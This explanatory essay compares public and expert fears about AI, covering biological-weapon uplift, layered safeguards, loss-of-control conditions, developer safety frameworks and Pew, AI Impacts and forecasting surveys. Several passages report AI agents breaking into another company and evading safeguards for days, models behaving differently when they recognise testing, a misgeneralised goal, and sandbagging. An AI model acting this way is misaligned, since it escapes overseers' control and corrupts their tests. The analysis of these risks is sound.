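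For biological weapons, the crucial question is how much AI adds to what people could do without it. Researchers call this "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who have an AI system with people who have only, say, the internet. They can't lawfully ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they often use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Early studies found little or no uplift, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a later one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. Another study found that one model was better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures.

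Even with a good answer from an AI, the group would need equipment, controlled materials and practical skill to make a weapon. Some experts think these remain serious obstacles for beginners. Others worry more that AI would help trained people work faster. Addressing both concerns requires different protections, because a filter that stops a beginner may only slow down a specialist who needs help with one small step.

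Developers try to combine several safeguards so that if one fails, another may still work. Suppose a filter, a check on users and a control on materials each stop nine attempts in ten. One attempt in 1,000 gets past all three if they fail independently, but one in ten does if the same trick defeats them all. Lay accounts that go straight from "terrorists will use AI" to mass death leave out the safeguards and how likely they are to fail together.

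Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to do so, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. An AI system with access to cloud computing and permission to run code has far more opportunity than one that only answers customers' questions.

The tendency is probably the hardest part to picture without imagining a motive from a film. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, which during training looked exactly like learning to collect the coin. An agent could acquire a harmful goal in the same way, without anything like hatred of people.

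Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* describes OpenAI's concern about a company letting such a system do most of its AI research. AI could then advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and they could lose practical control over its development. The system might pass an unwanted goal on to its successors. Tests might miss this, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and can behave differently afterwards. OpenAI said this kind of fully autonomous self-improvement wasn't happening yet.

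AI systems are quickly getting closer to meeting the three conditions. Bengio and colleagues concluded from research published before December 2025 that existing systems couldn't cause a loss of control, partly because agents failed at long tasks. In the July break-in, agents evaded weak safeguards for days, though this fell far short of a permanent loss of control.

People can be right to fear something without knowing the steps that would lead to it. But an answer that contains only a culprit and a disaster gives researchers little idea of what would reassure the respondent.

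### When developers promise to act

A developer's threshold is a level of capability at which the developer promises to add protection or hold back a model. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them voluntarily. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model is "High" in any of these areas if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

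OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts much of what people mean by AI beyond human control on a list for further research, separate from the areas the company tracks. The list includes long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity was the only tracked area in which a threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment, and that OpenAI had not yet said how it would respond to a model rated Critical.

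That gap became important in September 2026. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* reports that OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with Critical cyber capabilities. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding every step. OpenAI planned to restrict access at first. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead and that it was already revising the whole framework by August. The 2025 categories may therefore not last.

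Anthropic's 2025 policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, set AI Safety Levels, with stricter protection for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of a junior researcher at the company. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the third level because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the weapons threshold, although its tests hadn't shown that it had. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5's reasoning model, so stricter protection doesn't always mean that a company has proved a model dangerous.

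The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most advanced models, it names four risks that every company must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies set their own risk levels and must justify them to regulators. The EU calls these dangers "systemic risks", but Bengio and colleagues use that phrase for effects on jobs and human autonomy.

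### Public fears and official thresholds

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's catalogue, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, includes nearly every fear in the surveys. It lists scams, worse employment, overreliance on AI and autonomous weapons, as well as AI systems that pursue their own goals. The thresholds cover far fewer of the fears in the surveys.

| Danger | Evidence of public worry | Bengio and colleagues | OpenAI's 2025 thresholds | The EU code's four risks |
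|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Most common worry in the JL Partners poll | Yes | No | No |
| Job losses | 64% on Anthropic's list | Yes | No | No |
| Dependence on AI | 56% on Anthropic's list | Yes | No | No |
| Misinformation and manipulation | 52% on Anthropic's list (misinformation) | Yes | No longer | Yes, if harmful and on a large scale |
| AI beyond human control | 27% on Anthropic's list (rogue AI) | Yes | Mostly under research | Yes |
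| Biological weapons | Part of malicious use in the interviews, no separate figure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | No figure in the polls described so far | Yes, as a route to loss of control | Yes | Not one of the four |

One reading of the table is that the public misjudges the gravest risks. People worry about scams because they have had suspicious calls, but nobody has had an experience that would make them fear automated AI research. The $893 million in AI-related losses that the FBI counted would have to grow more than two hundredfold to reach even $200 billion. An engineered disease could kill far more people than any fraud, and society might not get a chance to learn from the first attack.

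But the surveys mostly asked people what worried them, while the companies were deciding which capabilities should trigger special safeguards. A father can worry more about a fake call from his daughter than about a pandemic and still agree that the pandemic would be worse. Most people in Quinnipiac's poll were also concerned about human survival, though many of them may have no account of how AI would threaten it. Experts share some of the familiar fears too. MIT Sloan reports that false information was among the five risks a panel of experts expected to cause the most severe harm.

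The frameworks may instead be narrow by design, and OpenAI's five conditions support this reading. Fraud is an old crime, and a bank can sometimes recover the money. Job losses could be large enough, since four million people each losing $50,000 a year would together lose $200 billion a year. But they would probably happen gradually, through thousands of employers' decisions, and no test of a model before its release could measure them well. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish security failures, which more often lead to technical fixes, from safety harms, which depend more on companies' rules, cooperation between institutions and new laws. A developer that leaves unemployment out of its thresholds may think that governments should deal with it.

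This explains most of the mismatch better than public ignorance does, but the companies may still have drawn the line in the wrong place. Persuasion is the clearest reason for doubt. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the company then stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

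Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found OpenAI's reasoning unconvincing. He accepted that society has to respond to many forms of persuasion, but not that this excused the company. The Critical level in the earlier version described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. It is hard to see why the harm from such a model would be too small to track. The EU code kept manipulation on its list, so a narrow framework could include it.

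The requirement that a danger be novel, and either immediate or irreversible, also favours some victims over others. It lets a company leave out a familiar, reversible harm that builds up slowly across millions of people, even if the total is enormous. Few Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, and choosing which harms to track is part of that decision.

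## Surveys that put similar questions to experts and the public

Experts' written lists of risks are hard to compare with polls because the experts weren't answering poll questions. In 2024, Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to AI experts and the American public. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) report that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The two groups were much closer on misuse. Most people in both were very worried about AI impersonating people, and a slightly larger share of experts than of the public were very worried about AI spreading inaccurate information.

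### Whom Pew counted as an expert

For the public sample, Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from 12 to 18 August 2024. They belonged to a panel that Pew recruits from randomly chosen home addresses, and Pew weighted their answers to match the adult population.

Nobody keeps a list of American AI experts, so Pew compiled one from the names of people who had presented or published work at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. The conferences ranged from academic meetings to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. Pew found 8,377 people who seemed to live in the United States and emailed nearly all of them. Early invitations got few replies, so Pew began offering a $25 gift card. In the end, 1,013 experts took part, a response rate of 12%.

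Of the experts who replied to Pew Research Center's survey, 40% were students and 40% were under 30. Two-thirds worked at a college or university and about a fifth at a private company. Three-quarters were men. Pew didn't weight their answers, because there are no reliable figures for the whole profession, and it warns that the results represent only the experts who replied. The stated margin of error of 3.1 points doesn't account for any difference in views between them and the 88% who didn't reply.

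### Similar worries about misuse, different worries about work

Pew asked both groups how concerned they were about seven possible problems. The table shows the shares who were "extremely" or "very" concerned, from the full results (Pew Research Center, 2025). Some figures are sums of two rounded percentages, so they may be a point off.

| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% |
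| AI misusing people's personal information | 70% | 59% |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 55% | 55% |

Both groups had the same top three concerns, but in a different order. Impersonation is the clearest case of misuse on the list, and 49% of the public were "extremely" concerned about it, compared with 30% of experts. The item about personal information is less clear. Pew asked about information "being misused by AI", but a respondent could easily have been thinking of a hacker or a company.

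Job loss ranked sixth among the public's worries but first on Anthropic's list, which also included criminal uses of AI. Anthropic's lower threshold for counting something as a worry may explain part of the difference.

Overall, 39% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years, compared with 64% of the public. But experts were more likely than the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers, by 62% to 33%. One expert told Pew that truck drivers would "be gone in 10, 20 years probably". Ron Theusch, the Minnesota driver who feared for his work, was closer to the experts on this point than to most other Americans.

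Experts were also more pessimistic than the public about elections, which 61% of experts and 50% of the public expected AI to harm. About one in ten in each group expected it to help. More than half of each group expected AI to harm the news that people get.

The two groups had similar views on the control and regulation of AI. More than half of each group wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both also worried more about too little regulation than too much (58% of the public and 56% of experts). Most people in both groups had little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, or that the government would regulate it effectively.

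### Whether experts also put misuse first

Pew's list of concerns didn't include AI acting on its own. In the closest questions, Pew asked how likely certain developments were within 20 years. Among the public, 35% said AI was extremely or very likely to "cause major harm to humans", compared with 20% of experts. Including "somewhat likely" answers raises the figures to 67% and 50%. Pew didn't specify who or what would cause the harm, so the answers don't separate fear of misuse from fear of AI acting on its own.

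Pew also asked whether AI would "think on its own". Among the public, 40% said this was extremely or very likely, compared with 25% of experts, while 48% of experts thought it unlikely. The question is a poor measure of fear because a machine could think for itself and do no harm. OpenAI's agents also broke into another company, although nobody had established whether they could think.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asks AI researchers more directly about dangers. It surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, and its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest survey, from 2024. The overview describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", but doesn't show how researchers ranked particular dangers.

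The edition before it, from 2023, asked researchers how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. TIME (2024) quotes one about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, which is misuse by a government, and another about AI worsening economic inequality, which fits neither fear. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that more than half of the researchers thought six of the scenarios, including the spread of misinformation, deserved substantial or extreme concern. According to AI Impacts, at least a third thought so about every scenario. These totals show that researchers took a wide range of dangers seriously, but not whether misuse concerned them more than AI pursuing the wrong goals.

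There is more direct evidence in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts from several countries. It used the Delphi method, in which researchers question experts repeatedly and show them anonymous feedback from the group. Each expert chose the three risks, out of 24, that they were most concerned would cause harm between 2025 and 2030:

| Risk | Experts who put it in their top three |
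|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Centralization of power | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
| Loss of a shared reality | 21.6% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

The leading risk got only about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have got if the experts had spread their choices evenly. Two of the top three are plainly forms of misuse, and a centralization of power could be one too. Of the five, only AI with dangerous capabilities suggests a threat from the system itself, and people could misuse those capabilities too. AI pursuing its own goals, which has its own category in the MIT AI Risk Repository, isn't among the five. These experts seem to have put misuse first, as the public does, but the gaps between the five are small enough to be due to chance. The experts may also have favoured misuse because the period was short and misuse was already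 common, while other dangers depend on more advanced systems.

The experts' top concerns didn't always match their severity ratings. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth as a top concern but 20th for severity. Experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields but chose their top concerns from the whole list, and the study suggests that risks outside their fields may have seemed more salient. A specialist in cyberattacks, for example, may worry about how chatbots affect lonely people for much the same reasons as anyone else.

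The danger that experts put first can depend on which experts are asked. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concerns they raised most often were the concentration of power and rapid progress out of public view. But the interviews were about automating AI research, which would have brought that danger to mind, and 25 people are too few to represent the profession. Academics were also more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, so the mix of employers would have affected the result.

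### Extinction in percentages and in words

Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction seem low compared with the polls, but the difference may be smaller than it appears. One question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median was 5% for three of its four similar questions and 10% for the other.

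Depending on the question, between a third and a half of the researchers put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of extinction. Many people would call a 10% chance of extinction high. If the researchers would too, about the same share of them as of the public would have chosen "high risk". We don't know whether they would, because AI Impacts asked them for numbers, while the pollsters offered words. The researchers' 5% also includes extinction through misuse.

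Who answers a survey can matter more than how much they know. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used a question adapted from AI Impacts'. The audience's mean estimate beforehand was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean. People who worry about extinction are more likely to attend such an event. However, the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and asked it more than two years later, so the makeup of the audience may not explain the whole gap.

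### What forecasting panels add

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey from spring 2026. One question was when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

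The question is about ability, not harm, so it doesn't measure either fear directly. But an AI system would probably need to be able to work alone for long periods to escape human control, and the public expected AI to gain this ability later than the experts did. Overestimating how fast AI is improving is therefore a less likely explanation for why Americans fear it more than experts do. This evidence is indirect, because different people answered Pew's questions about harm almost two years earlier, and few of them were probably thinking of software tasks.

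All three groups gave similar answers about the near future. In April, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human 1.5 hours, and the groups expected this to rise to between 3 and 3.5 hours by the end of 2026. The public was therefore more cautious mainly in its longer-term forecasts.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the institute questions the same experts repeatedly, which shows whether individuals change their minds. Surveys that recruit new people each time can't easily separate a change of opinion from a change of respondents. The results from a fixed panel still depend on which experts the institute chose and how it words the questions.

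### When the public and experts disagree

Where experts and the public differ, it makes sense to treat the experts' answers as correct on a question such as how a language model works. It makes less sense on a question about jobs or elections, because someone who presents a paper on image recognition may know little about labour markets or voters. There is no correct amount of concern about losing human connection, so a difference there doesn't show that the public is mistaken.

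Experts also have more to gain. In Pew's survey, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally more than harm them, compared with 24% of the public. Their careers depend on AI, so some of their optimism about AI's effect on the country may reflect their own prospects. Company pay doesn't seem to be the main reason, though, because university experts were only a little less optimistic than those at companies (55% and 63% expected a positive effect on the country). The two groups differed more on trust, with 60% of university experts having little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Academics also have a stake in AI, since many depend on it for research money and some of the students probably hope for jobs at those companies.

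The large number of men in the expert sample explains only a small part of the gap. Among the experts, 63% of men expected a positive effect, compared with 36% of women. If Pew had questioned equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, still nearly three times the public's.

### Does knowing or using AI make people less afraid?

Pew's survey seems to support the idea that people fear AI because they are unfamiliar with it. In the survey, 98% of experts and a third of the public had used a chatbot, while 15% of experts and 51% of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Anthropic also found that Americans who used AI heavily worried less.

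Neither result shows that knowledge or use reduced the fear. People who like AI are more likely to study it and work in it, and people who dislike it may avoid chatbots. Good experiences could also lead to more use and less fear. Among people who had used chatbots, 61% of experts found them extremely or very helpful, compared with 33% of the public. Experts may know how to get better results, or chatbots may be more useful in their jobs.

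Experts also disagree with each other more than we would expect if expertise alone removed fear. The men and women in Pew's sample worked in the same field, but almost two-thirds of the men expected a positive effect, compared with more than a third of the women. Experts who are optimistic about AI can also have serious fears. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought that machines able to match human abilities were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

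Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that about half of adults were using chatbots by February 2026, up from the third who had ever used one in August 2024. Concern about AI hardly changed over roughly the same period. In June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, one point more than in 2024, and 9% were more excited (Pew Research Center, 2026).

This is weaker evidence against the idea than it appears. If starting to use a chatbot made people 20 percentage points less likely to be more concerned than excited, the roughly 17% of adults who are new users would lower the national figure by only about 3 points. A few months of bad news could easily offset that.

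The results by age are harder to reconcile with a strong calming effect from chatbot use. Adults under 30 probably use chatbots more than older people, yet Pew Research Center found that most of the rise in their concern since 2021 came after 2024, when 39% were more concerned than excited. Among those aged 50 to 64, the share fell from 56% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Young people may be reacting to a difficult job market or to AI's effects on their education, and might have become even more worried without chatbots.

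To test whether using a chatbot changes people's fears, researchers could give a randomly chosen group of non-users a chatbot and some training for several months, then compare their fears with those of people who got neither. They would need to ask about each danger separately. Learning how easily a program can copy a voice might make people more afraid of fraud, while watching a chatbot fail at simple tasks might make them less afraid that AI will take over. These changes could cancel out in answers to a general question about concern.
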